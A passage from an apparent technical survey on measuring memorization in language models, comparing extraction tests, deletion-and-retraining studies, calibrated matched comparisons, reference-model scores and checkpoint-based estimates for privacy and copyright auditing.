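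None of these studies reports a rank correlation between counterfactual scores and extraction rates across a large set of natural training texts, so an auditor has no measurement of how often the two would disagree about a typical document. Researchers could measure this by running an extraction test on a collection of models like the 400 that Zhang and colleagues trained on RealNews. Training the models takes nearly all the computation, and prompting them with the openings of a few thousand documents would add little.

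## Does reproducing a text show that the model learned it from that text?

When a model reproduces a long passage word for word, the obvious conclusion is that it trained on that passage. An auditor who can't see the training data has to rely on this conclusion, but most extraction experiments don't, because they start from known training data.

One way to test whether a model learned the passages it can reproduce from those passages themselves is to delete them from the training data, train a new model on the rest, and see whether it can reproduce them too. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* and found that the retrained models still completed many of the deleted passages. Researchers disagree about what that implies.

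### Deleting passages and retraining

Liu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every document in its training data and listed the passages for which greedy decoding produced the next 25 tokens exactly. The smallest model completed 76,648 passages and the largest completed 175,813. For each model, they then deleted the passages it had completed from the training data and trained a new model of the same size from scratch.

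Deleting a passage requires a rule for what counts as the same text. The mildest rule removed only exact copies of the full 50 tokens. Stricter rules removed any stretch of text that shared 20, 10 or 5 consecutive tokens with a listed passage.

| What the team deleted | Share of training data deleted | Passages still completed, 1.6-billion-parameter model | Range across four model sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
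| Exact 50-token copies | 0.05% | 40.1% | 40.1–47.9% |
| Anything sharing 20 tokens in a row | 0.6% | 8.0% | 8.0–9.8% |
| Anything sharing 10 tokens in a row | 1.6% | 2.6% | 2.5–4.0% |
| Anything sharing 5 tokens in a row | 31% | 1.1% | 1.0–1.8% |

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment with exact deletion while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. The model completed 74.4% of the deleted passages. The two studies used different training data, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but both found the effect.

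A retrained model is an OUT model for every passage on its list. The list contains only passages that the original 1.6-billion-parameter model completed, and the model retrained after exact deletion completed 40% of them. Deleting every exact copy therefore lowered the rate of exact reproduction from 1 to 0.40, an average effect of 0.60. The true effect is probably smaller, since a second model trained on the full data would also have missed some of the passages by chance. Deleting only one document would usually have an even smaller effect, because any other exact copies would remain. For a large minority of the passages that the original model could recite, no single document seems to have been necessary.

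That share may be lower for ordinary prose. The team tested only the openings of documents, where websites tend to put titles, menus and other standard text.

### What the surviving passages were

A random sample of the passages that survived exact deletion is mostly boilerplate, including citations from a study-guide website, pages about family names that differ only in the surname, and slide-show transcripts that print their title twice. A model can finish one of these transcripts without having seen it, because the title it has to produce is already in the prompt.

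The retrained model could also still complete some famous texts, such as the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. The deletion rule removed only exact matches, so the training data still contained a copy of the amendment that left out the comma after "prosecutions" and wrote "state" without a capital.

Even under the 20-token rule, a model could still recite some of the Constitution, including the clause that makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." Short quotations from the clause, and versions with small changes scattered through them, can share many words with the original without sharing 20 tokens in a row, so the rule doesn't remove them. The model could apparently put the clause together from such fragments.

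Under the 5-token rule, most survivors were patterns, such as the alphabet, the ten times table, abbreviations of American states in alphabetical order, and a calendar that listed each day of a week with its date. But one was a list of the first American presidents with their years in office. The model couldn't have worked out those names and dates from rules of English or arithmetic, so it must have learned them from its training data, presumably from text that worded them differently.

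To find out where the surviving passages came from, Liu and colleagues searched the training data for similar text. The search took a lot of computation, so they ran it for only six passages, two from each of the three milder rules. They found similar text for all six, but they counted anything within 20 token edits of a 50-token passage as similar. By this standard, a page giving the land area of one town matches a page that gives different figures for another town.

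They also gave the surviving passages to an ordinary GPT-2 and to a model trained on separate web pages from the same collection. These models could complete a larger share of the surviving passages when the deletion rule was stricter. This fits the view that stricter deletion leaves mainly text that many models can predict. The 5-token rule removed almost a third of the training data, so the last row of the table reflects a smaller training set as well as the loss of the listed passages.

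The team found no surviving case that seemed to require more than rebuilding a passage from similar text or continuing a recognisable pattern. They also fine-tuned models on deliberately altered versions of a recent text. Some of the models learned to complete the original, even though the altered versions shared no long run of tokens with it.

Liu and colleagues attribute these results to definitions of training data that depend on shared runs of tokens, which can label a text as absent when the model has trained on almost all of its content. The results also matter for anyone who asks a developer to delete a text, because a model retrained without the text may still print it, even though such retraining is widely regarded as the best possible way to make a model forget.

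### Do near-duplicates count as training data?

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues deny that these completions undermine extraction as evidence. In their view, a model that has trained on a copy with one comma missing has trained on the text. They define membership in the training data $\mathbb{D}$ accordingly. A sequence $s$ is a member if

$$\min_{y \in \mathbb{D}} d(y,s) \le \varepsilon,$$

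where $d$ measures how different two sequences of the same length are, for example by counting token edits, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. With $\varepsilon = 0$, only exact copies count. With even a small tolerance, the Sixth Amendment never left the training data, and a model that completes it is showing ordinary memorization.

They object that Liu's team didn't remove near-duplicates from the text it treated as unseen. The objection is convincing for exact deletion, which produced the 40% figure, but much weaker for the 5-token rule. Two 50-token passages that share no five consecutive tokens must differ by at least ten edits, because fewer edits would leave a run of five unchanged. Cooper and colleagues allow up to five edits when they look for near-copies in books. By that standard, the 5-token rule removed every near-duplicate, and the retrained models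 still completed between 1.0% and 1.8% of the passages.

The rule could still have missed copies that a human reader would recognise. For example, putting a lower-case text in capitals can change most of its tokens, even though the words stay the same. But near-duplicates can't explain why a model can continue the alphabet or a times table. Those cases require testing whether a passage is easier for the model than similar text it wasn't trained on.

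### The need for a matched comparison

A matched comparison runs the same extraction test on training text and on similar text from outside the training data. Cooper and colleagues begin with an intentionally absurd test. They gave a chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B a passage and asked it to repeat the passage exactly. It succeeded with 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 newer passages, so the test doesn't measure memorization. Without the newer passages for comparison, the 70.1% might have looked like a high extraction rate.

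They found the same problem in a more serious method, which searches for an artificial prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter. Using a slightly relaxed version, they got Llama 2 13B to produce the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. The model can't have memorised Brunson's remark, so passing this test doesn't show that it memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

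Earlier studies often tried their methods on unseen text as an informal check. Cooper and colleagues use unseen text to set the threshold for claiming memorization:

1. Choose the passages to test, and a set of $N$ control passages that the model has not trained on, even as near-duplicates. The controls should have the same source, format and length as the test passages.
2. Fix the model, the type of prompt, the decoding method and the score. The score is usually the generation probability.
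3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate $\alpha$, which is how often an unseen passage may wrongly count as memorised. Calculate $K = \lfloor \alpha(N+1) \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down.
4. Score the controls and sort them from highest to lowest. The $K$th highest score is the threshold.
5. Score each test passage in the same way, and claim that the model memorised it only if its score is strictly above the threshold.

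With 5,000 controls and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, $K = 5$, so a test passage must score higher than the fifth-highest control. If the model has never seen the test passage, and the passage is no different in kind from the controls, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 5,001 scores. It scores higher than the fifth-highest control only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%. Ties can only lower this probability.

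The guarantee applies to one passage at a time, so someone who tests 5,000 unseen passages should expect about five false claims. With $N$ controls, the test can't guarantee a false-positive rate below $1/(N+1)$. As with any failed extraction, a score below the threshold doesn't rule out memorization.

The method could work even for a short secret, such as the footbridge notice's reference number, which is only a few tokens long and had a generation probability of 0.01 in the earlier example. A researcher could collect 999 council notices published after the model's training data ended and calculate the probability of each reference number in the same way. If the highest was one in a million, the footbridge notice would pass easily. Short suffixes are a problem when other text of the same kind is easy to predict, but random reference numbers are hard to predict.

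### What calibration changes on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the method to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They tested 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data ended, and used 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024 as controls. Each passage had a 50-token prefix and a suffix of either 10 or 50 tokens.

| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
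|---|---|---|
| Training passages completed by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor from unseen passages | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability needed for a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Calibrated memorization rate at that level | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The model correctly completed 10-token suffixes for 7.54% of training passages and 1.84% of unseen ones. A study that tested only training passages would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorization. The comparison shows that a 10-token match from Wikipedia is weak evidence on its own, though it doesn't identify which completions were merely predictable. Shorter matches are nearly worthless as evidence, since the model correctly produced the next single token for 65% of training passages and 58% of unseen ones.

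The floor for 50-token suffixes is close to zero, and even that is too high, because it comes from a single control passage that turned out to contain text from before the training cut-off.

The bottom row of the table gives the share of training passages above the probability threshold, minus the false-positive rate. Longer suffixes produce fewer exact copies but more valid claims of memorization, because a model almost never assigns an appreciable probability to 50-token suffixes that were not in its training data. A one-in-10,000 probability is therefore much stronger evidence of memorization for a 50-token suffix than for a 10-token one.

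Mistakes in choosing controls can have large effects. The team eventually found that 12 of its 5,000 controls contained older text. Removing them raised the calibrated rate for 50-token suffixes from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest level, where a passage has to beat every control. Contaminated controls make the test too cautious. Controls that are harder to predict than the test passages lower the threshold, so the test accepts too many unseen passages.

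### A novel and its successor

An auditor who cares about one particular book has no wider population of passages to sample. For this case, Cooper and colleagues paired four books from Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors. For Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* (2003), the control was *The Secret of Secrets* (2025), from the same series. They scored overlapping 50-token suffixes throughout both books, as the earlier study of whole books did. They used the highest probability in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten, as the threshold for the older one.

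New books can quote older texts that the model was trained on. The control for *The Hunger Games*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the training data. A single such quotation could push the threshold close to 1, so the team looked for reused text among the highest-scoring control passages, checked each case by hand and removed it.

The table gives each book's coverage for Llama 3.1 70B, counting suffixes above the book's own threshold.

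| Book | Threshold | Coverage | Coverage with a threshold 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | $10^{-21}$ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | $10^{-27}$ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | $10^{-24}$ | 31.3% | 28.4% |

In the fourth book, Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, only one passage passed. This is reassuring, because it is about what we would expect for a book the model hadn't memorised.

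A probability of $10^{-21}$ over 50 tokens corresponds to a geometric mean of about 38% per token. No passage of Brown's own prose in the newer novel had a higher probability. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* uses a fixed threshold of 0.1%, which requires a mean of about 87% per token. This threshold is therefore far stricter than necessary to show that a model memorised part of a novel, though it would be much too lenient for 10-token suffixes from Wikipedia.

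Each book threshold is the highest score found in one comparison book. It doesn't give a false-positive rate, because overlapping passages from one novel aren't independent samples and two novels by the same author can differ in how predictable they are. But most of the coverage remains at a threshold 100,000 times higher, so modest differences between the paired books are unlikely to explain the results.

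### A definition with two conditions

A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ may be memorised, but nobody will ever see the model produce it by sampling. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, you would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose that a passage is extractably memorised only if it meets two conditions:

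- Its score is above the threshold from a matched comparison.
- A fixed procedure reproduces it within a realistic number of queries, with a chosen high probability.

The illustrative threshold is a 95% chance of extracting a passage at least once in 100,000 queries, which requires each query to have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of success. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* meets both conditions word for word, or 18.7% counting near-copies with up to five token edits. By this account, the model memorised most of the novel, but a user could extract only about an eighth of it exactly.

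The definition doesn't require random sampling, because other decoding methods can sometimes find a passage sooner. A beam search that takes about as much compute as 20 samples recovered 10.4% of the novel verbatim, including 1.8% of the novel that 100,000 random samples would probably have missed.

The new definition is narrower than the older ones. The page that lists the numbers from 1 to 400 would pass many of the older tests, but it fails the first condition of the new definition because the model would continue an unseen list of numbers just as well.

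### What remains of the dispute

The two teams disagree less than their papers suggest. Cooper and colleagues say Liu's team considers extraction unreliable evidence of memorization. But Liu's team reports a high overlap between the text a model completes and the text it trained on, and attributes the exceptions to near-duplicates, fragments and simple patterns. Both teams accept that a text can be present in the training data without an exact copy. Neither has shown a model reproducing a long, unpredictable passage after training on ordinary data that contained nothing like it.

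There is still no agreement on how similar two texts must be to count as the same. A copy of the Sixth Amendment that is missing a comma clearly counts as the same text. It is less clear whether two pages about different towns are near-duplicates if they share a template but contain different figures. They might count as different under a tolerance of five edits but as the same under a tolerance of 20. Template pages also make it hard to find controls, because any new page built from the same template may count as a near-duplicate of something in the training data.

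Agreeing on a tolerance still leaves open which comparison to make. A matched comparison tests whether one model predicts a passage more easily than similar passages it never saw. A counterfactual score compares different models on the same passage. The table shows both measures for three of the invented training items.

| Item | Likely result of a matched comparison | Counterfactual score for one page |
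|---|---|---|
| Counting sequence | Fails, because the model continues unseen number lists equally well | 0.01 |
| Proverb | Passes, because the model can't complete newly coined sayings | 0.00 |
| Footbridge notice | Passes, because the model can't guess the reference numbers of newer notices | 0.45 |

The proverb is the important case for an auditor because the model must have learned its wording from the training data but did not need any single page. The constitutional clause on federal law is a real example. It would almost certainly pass a matched comparison, yet after the team deleted every stretch of training text that shared 20 consecutive tokens with it, a retrained model still completed it.

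Other documents can also help a model predict a passage without containing its wording. Suppose the training data includes a Wikipedia entry about an event in 2022 and many news reports about the same event. The reports make the names and dates in the entry easier to predict. A control entry about an event in 2024 gets no such help, so the older entry may score higher even if the model stored little of its exact wording. A matched comparison can't separate the effect of the entry from the effect of the reports, because it doesn't remove any training data.

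A suffix can also fail the matched comparison despite a very large counterfactual effect. A 10-token suffix from Wikipedia needed a probability above 0.95 to pass at the 0.1% level, so it would fail if training on one document raised its probability from 0.001 to 0.90. The threshold comes from the most predictable controls, not from how predictable the suffix would have been without training on that document.

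Matched comparisons take much less computation. A rank-based test needs at least 999 controls to reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. When the controls are texts, the researcher only has to run each one through the finished model, whereas each control model trained without the passage requires a full training run.

A calibrated extraction result can therefore support the claim that a model learned a passage, in some form, from its training data. To claim that the model learned it from a particular document, an auditor also needs evidence that the model could not have learned the same words from any other document. A search of the training data might be enough for the reference number in the footbridge notice, but it would turn up thousands of other possible sources for the proverb.

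## Can the with-and-without comparison be approximated cheaply?

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models per dataset, each with only about 112 million parameters. The training time for this design rises steeply with model size. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) puts the time to train 127 models with 10 million parameters each at 9 hours on one graphics processor. For models with a billion parameters, it's 932 hours. Each of those models trains on only about half a billion tokens, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Training time is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training 127 models with 8 billion parameters each on as much text as Llama 3 would take one processor about 200 million hours, or more than 20,000 years. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) still describes retraining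 as the main obstacle to routine large-scale privacy audits.

The first few models provide most of the benefit, though. When Hayes and colleagues attacked a 140-million-parameter model, going from 1 reference model to 8 improved the attack's success by 13.3%. Going from 8 to 64 added 7.6%, and going from 128 to 256 added 0.2%. A much smaller experiment might therefore be good enough.

### Choosing a reference

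Ustaomeroglu and colleagues write most memorization scores in one form:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log q(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big].$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, $p$ is the probability under the model being tested, and $q$ is the probability under a reference. The score depends heavily on the reference. Suppose the tested model gives "nine" a probability of 0.98 at the end of the proverb. If the reference is random guessing among 50,000 tokens, $p$ is 49,000 times as high as $q$. If the reference is a model trained on other websites' copies of the proverb, $p$ and $q$ are about equal and the score is close to zero.

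Some references need no second model, such as the compressed file size used in the attack on GPT-2, or the model's own probability for the text in lower case or with a few words changed. These take almost no computation, but they only roughly estimate how hard the text is to predict. A model trained without the text gives a much better estimate.

### Two halves of one dataset

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues split a dataset at random into two equal halves and train one model on each in the same way. For a text in the first half, the second model is the reference. The target reference advantage (TRA) is

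$$\operatorname{TRA}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log p_{\text{own half}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{other half}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big].$$

Anything a model can learn from either half raises both probabilities, so it cancels out in the comparison. For a text in the second half, the models swap roles, so two training runs are enough to score the whole dataset. Together, the two runs process the dataset once per epoch, while Zhang's 400 runs, each on a random quarter of the dataset, processed it 100 times per epoch.

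A random split that puts $x$ in the first half makes that half a random half of the data containing $x$, and the other a random half without it. These are exactly the training sets of the IN and OUT models at $r = 0.5$, which is why TRA is an unbiased estimate of the counterfactual score at that inclusion rate. The halves aren't independent, because every text missing from one is in the other, but the expected value of a difference doesn't depend on that:

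$$\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{TRA}(x)] = \mathbb{E}[\text{log-probability} \mid x \in S] - \mathbb{E}[\text{log-probability} \mid x \notin S].$$

A score that is right on average can still be badly wrong for one text. Suppose a text has two copies, and one copy is enough to raise accuracy from 0.35 to 0.95. The counterfactual score at $r = 0.5$ is 0.30. But the measured difference is 0.60 if a split puts both copies in the same half and zero if it separates them, so no single split gives 0.30. Reducing the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.05 would take 36 splits, even if training added no noise.

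One pair of models is much better at measuring the average over many texts, which is the gap in loss between new text and training text. The method suits fine-tuning, where a second run is practical. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used it to study fine-tuning in models with up to 8 billion parameters. For a large model trained from scratch, the two half-size runs would take about as much compute as the original training. They would also produce two new models, so the scores would describe the training procedure rather than the released model.

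### How close does the reference need to be?

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much the reference model matters. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which had published enough for them to rebuild the exact order of the data. They matched documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, then inserted one from each pair at random. The insertions replaced about 0.2% of the training sequences. The institute's own run was otherwise identical, so its model served as the one trained without the documents.

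The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document from each pair inserted once. The table shows the chance that a score ranks a random inserted document above a random held-out one. It also shows the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the model trained on a collection.

| Reference | Ranking success (chance is 0.5) | Pairs needed |
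|---|---|---|
| None, only the model's log-probability | 0.519 | not reported |
| The checkpoint from before this stage of training | 0.603 | 87 |
| An official run with the data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The official run with the same order | 0.767 | 13 |

A reference model trained on the same data in a different order was nearly as good as the exact twin. This is encouraging for anyone who can retrain, but an outsider would first have to reconstruct the developer's data mixture. Of the scores tested that use no reference model, the best reached only 0.566.

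Even the exact twin gave weak evidence about any one document. Inserting a document raised its log-probability by 0.0221 per token on average, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The standard deviation across pairs was 0.0309, and in about 15% of pairs the held-out document gained more than the inserted one. The team estimates that the random order of the data accounts for only about 12% of the variance. Much of the rest seems to come from the other inserted documents, which changed the model's predictions unevenly. About 90% of the inserted text came from arXiv, a site for scientific papers. ArXiv papers that neither model was trained on gained 0.0421 per token, more than the 0.0232 that insertion itself added for arXiv papers.

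Without the held-out partners, the team would have mistaken this general improvement for memorization. The same kind of noise should affect TRA, since the two halves of a dataset differ in every document, not just 0.2% of them.

The cleanest design changes a single passage and nothing else. Speck and Shepard (2026) did this in *Learned, Then Lost*, using 32 training runs of a 124-million-parameter model. They placed a 194-token passage in one training batch early in the run and repeated this with eight random seeds. Fifty steps later, for every seed, models that had trained on a passage of prose predicted it better than models that had trained on a different passage in the same position. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.025 per token for one passage and 0.079 for the other. Both limits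 are above the average effect that Banaei and colleagues measured, so the experiment could have missed a small lasting effect.

### Changing the prompt instead of the model

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh avoid retraining altogether in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*. Their reference is the same model with different prompts. For a prefix $p$ and suffix $s$, they calculate

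$$\frac{P(s \mid p)}{\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} P(s \mid q_i)},$$

where $q_1, \dots, q_c$ are prefixes drawn at random from the training data. A sequence counts as "prior-aware memorized" if $P(s \mid p)$ is high enough for extraction to be a realistic risk and the ratio is also above a cut-off.

Suppose two suffixes each have a probability of 0.6 after their own prefixes. If the first has an average probability of 0.2 after random prefixes, its ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so the model tends to produce it whatever came before. If the second has an average of 0.0002, its ratio is 0.6/0.0002 = 3,000, so its high probability depends strongly on its own prefix.

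Small averages are hard to estimate. Tiwari and colleagues used 5,000 random prefixes and repeated the measurement five times. An average of 0.0002 could come from just one prefix in 5,000 making the suffix certain. If such prefixes occur at that rate, a new sample of 5,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, which would make the ratio far higher.

To compare the ratio with counterfactual memorization, the team trained a small GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and chose 50 passages ending in names, some common, such as "United States of America", and others that occurred only once. For each passage, they trained another model on text that left out the prefix followed by the name but kept the name everywhere else. The logarithm of the ratio had a Pearson correlation of 0.71 with the counterfactual score and a Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, of 0.65.

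These figures probably overstate how well the method works. On the log scale, each score is $\log P(s \mid p)$ in the full model minus a different reference value. If that shared term and the two references varied independently and by equal amounts, the shared term alone would produce a correlation of 0.5. The experiment supports using the ratio as a rough guide to ranking, which is also how Tiwari and colleagues describe it.

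They then applied it to OPT and Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. In the largest models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that counted as extractable failed the ratio test, with the highest share among four-token names. About 40% also failed in a sample of passages that occur only once in the Pile, which suggests that a document count doesn't reliably indicate how common a passage's ending is.

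The test doesn't establish Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that a model could have produced the failing sequences without training on them, because no model in the large-scale experiment was trained without them. The result also depends on the cut-off, which is the average ratio for a few stock phrases such as "Thank you for your time and consideration". The end of that phrase is likely after its own beginning but unlikely after random text, so stock phrases can have high ratios themselves, which raise the cut-off and make more sequences fail. For four-token suffixes, the number of sequences that passed stayed stable until the team had lowered the cut-off by more than half, but this doesn't show that the cut-off separates memorised text from predictable text.

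Some of the published ratios are also hard to reconcile with the formula. For example, a passage from a novel in which a character called Emma is given a form to fill in has a ratio of 1.48. Under the formula, this would mean that random prompts produce the exact ending about two-thirds as often as the correct prefix does, which isn't plausible for 50 tokens of ordinary prose. The reported values may be per-token averages, although the definition doesn't include averaging.

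The counting sequence shows a more basic problem. A model gives "51, 52, 53" a very high probability after the numbers from 1 to 50 and almost none after a random web page, so the ratio of the two probabilities is huge. But the counterfactual score is only 0.01, because a model that had never seen the page with the sequence would continue it equally well.

The proverb would also get a high ratio, since "saves nine" rarely follows anything except "A stitch in time". Its counterfactual score is practically zero because there are other copies in the training data. The ratio can filter out endings that are common everywhere, but not endings that a model can work out from the prefix or learn from another document. Sampling more random prefixes wouldn't help. To find out whether the prefix alone is enough, an auditor has to run the same prompt on a different model.

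### Using the order of the training data

A developer who saves checkpoints during training already has models trained without a given text. If the text appears only once, at step 50,000, every earlier checkpoint was trained without it. But later checkpoints have also learned from all the other text in between.

Lesci and colleagues deal with this using difference-in-differences, a method from economics. They measure how much a model improves on a batch of training texts after training on it, then subtract the improvement on held-out texts over the same period. If $\overline{Y}_c(g)$ is the average log-probability at checkpoint $c$ of texts that the model trained on at step $g$, and $\overline{Y}_c(\infty)$ is the average for held-out texts, the estimate is

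$$\big[\overline{Y}_c(g)-\overline{Y}_{g-1}(g)\big]-\big[\overline{Y}_c(\infty)-\overline{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\big].$$

Here is an invented example, with log-probabilities per token:

| Texts | Before training on the batch | At a later checkpoint | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training batch | −3.00 | −2.60 | 0.40 |
| Held-out texts | −3.10 | −2.85 | 0.25 |

The model improved by 0.25 on text it never saw, so the estimated effect of training on the batch is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. The held-out texts were slightly harder from the start, but this doesn't affect the estimate because the method compares only changes.

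The estimate assumes that without training on the batch, the model would have improved on it by the same average amount as on the held-out texts ("parallel trends"). It also assumes that training on a batch has no effect before it happens ("no anticipation").

Parallel trends are plausible for a large random batch but not for a single text, so Lesci and colleagues estimate averages for groups of texts. If thousands of later pages cover the same event as a text, the method will wrongly attribute to the text what the model learned from those pages. Such cases tend to balance out in a random batch, but not in a batch taken entirely from one source, as the general improvement on arXiv papers in the OLMo experiment shows. Later copies of a text cause the same problem, which is one reason Lesci and colleagues used models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile.

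"Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles" applied the method to eight Pythia models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. It scored about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 points in training, or nearly 1.6 million evaluations per model. This takes a lot of computation but no training. Public checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the paper treated each block of 1,000 batches as one group.

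Training on a group always had some immediate effect, which tended to be larger at higher learning rates (the learning rate controls the size of each update). Much of the effect then faded, though it lasted longer in larger models, and the smallest model retained no detectable effect. At the end of the first epoch, the most recent groups were the best memorised, and many earlier ones no longer showed a significant effect.

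The pattern over time was similar across model sizes, so the 410-million-parameter model could be used to predict the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model well. Predicting which individual sequences a large model will memorise is much harder, and *Position* (2026), an essay on the study of training, lists it as an open problem.

A checkpoint-based estimate describes one particular training run, unlike the score from hundreds of subset models. This helps an auditor who is studying a released model, provided the developer has also released the checkpoints, the data order and suitable held-out text.

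Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used training order in another way in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, without needing intermediate checkpoints. To show that one model derives from another, they tested whether a finished model gives higher probabilities to texts that came later in training. If the developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model should show no such pattern. They found the pattern in most of the more than 40 fine-tuned Pythia and OLMo models they tested, which had 1 to 12 billion parameters. Results for individual texts were too noisy to be informative, but the trend was clear across many texts.

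However, the finished model alone may not show how much it has forgotten. Banaei and colleagues compared 24 checkpoints of their OLMo run with the matching official ones. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect, while those inserted after update 20,000 kept up to 82%. Yet early and late documents had similar effects at the end of training, so anyone with only the final model would have concluded that it had forgotten almost nothing. The effects were similar because the learning rate fell steadily to zero, which gave early documents a larger initial effect that then had longer to fade.

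### Deciding before training

A developer can also plan the comparison by choosing at random which texts to include. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters on as many as 500 billion tokens. They trained one model in each pair on ordinary data and the other on the same data with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted between 1 and 256 times. They chose at random which of these texts to insert and which to leave out. The same number of copies led to weaker memorization in the larger dataset, and models could forget texts that appeared only early in training.

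Bordt and Pawelczyk further reduced the computation needed by running ten experiments in a single training run. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the training tokens. The experiments could interfere with one another, so the team also developed a test for interactions and found them negligible in this case. These designs make with-and-without comparisons possible for fairly large models, but only for texts that someone chose to randomise before training.

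### Comparing the costs

| Method | Reference | Main computation | Access needed | What it can't provide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subsets | Many models trained without the text | Hundreds of training runs | Training data and procedure | A score for one released model |
| Complementary halves | One model trained on the other half | Two half-size training runs | Training data and procedure | Reliable scores for single texts |
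| Prior-aware ratio | The same model after random prefixes | Up to 25,000 evaluations per suffix | Token probabilities and a sample of training data | A test of whether the prefix makes the suffix predictable |
| Difference-in-differences | Earlier checkpoints and held-out texts | About 1.6 million evaluations per Pythia model | Checkpoints, data order and held-out texts | Scores for single texts |
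| Planned insertion | A twin model or randomly excluded texts | One or two training runs | Control of the data before training | Results for texts nobody randomised |

In artificial languages, Ghosh and colleagues used unseen strings of similar frequency as a baseline. This shortcut is harder to apply to ordinary text. For a council notice or a chapter of a novel, an auditor would have to decide which unseen texts are similar enough, and the score would depend on that choice.

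None of these methods gives a reliable with-and-without score for one ordinary text in a finished commercial model. The prior-aware ratio requires the least access, but it still needs token probabilities and a representative sample of the training data. An auditor of a chatbot that returns only text would have to estimate the probabilities by repeated sampling, which is impractical for suffixes that the model rarely produces.

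## How do the scores apply to a fact rather than a passage?

Both scores measure memorisation of particular pieces of text, and both can miss a fact that the model has learned well. For example, thousands of training pages state the capital of Australia in many different wordings, and people who ask a chatbot for it usually don't care which sentence it learned the answer from.

If a model always names Canberra when asked for a sentence about Australia's capital, but chooses among 5,000 equally likely wordings, a training sentence that matches one of them has a generation probability of 0.02%. That is below the 0.1% threshold from the study of whole books, although every output states the fact. The counterfactual score has the same problem with restatements as with copies, because every page can score zero even if the pages together taught the model the fact.

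Word-for-word tests can also err by overstating what a model knows, because a model may recite a text without being able to answer questions about it. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned some models on structured lists of facts about invented events, and others on news articles, blog posts and other ordinary documents about them. The models memorised most of the lists, but training on lists improved their answers to questions about the events the least. The lists' terse format may not be the only reason, since there were far fewer lists than documents and the models saw each list more often.

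### Asking for the fact in other words

Researchers usually adapt extraction to a fact with a closed-book question, which asks for the fact without supplying any text that contains it. They ask the question in several wordings and accept any reply that gives the right answer.

The score can be the share of wordings that produce the correct answer, which indicates how reliably an ordinary user would get the fact. It can also be whether at least one wording produces the correct answer, which is closer to the original idea of extractability. A lucky guess is more likely to count as memorisation under the second rule. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing the answer each time, ten independent attempts give it about a 40% chance of being right at least once.

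The name used in a question can affect whether a model recalls a fact, as can the phrasing. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) introduced RedirectQA, a test whose questions about the same fact use different names for the same person or thing. Testing with only one standard name could make a fact look more or less accessible than it is.

Wei and colleagues measured how much the prompt affects recall in their Hubble models. They inserted synthetic biographies into the training data, then asked for details such as a person's university. When the prompt included the preceding part of the biography, an 8-billion-parameter model was almost always right about people whose biographies appeared 16 times. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name. It also learned some kinds of detail better than others, so one correct answer doesn't show that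 a model has learned everything in a document.

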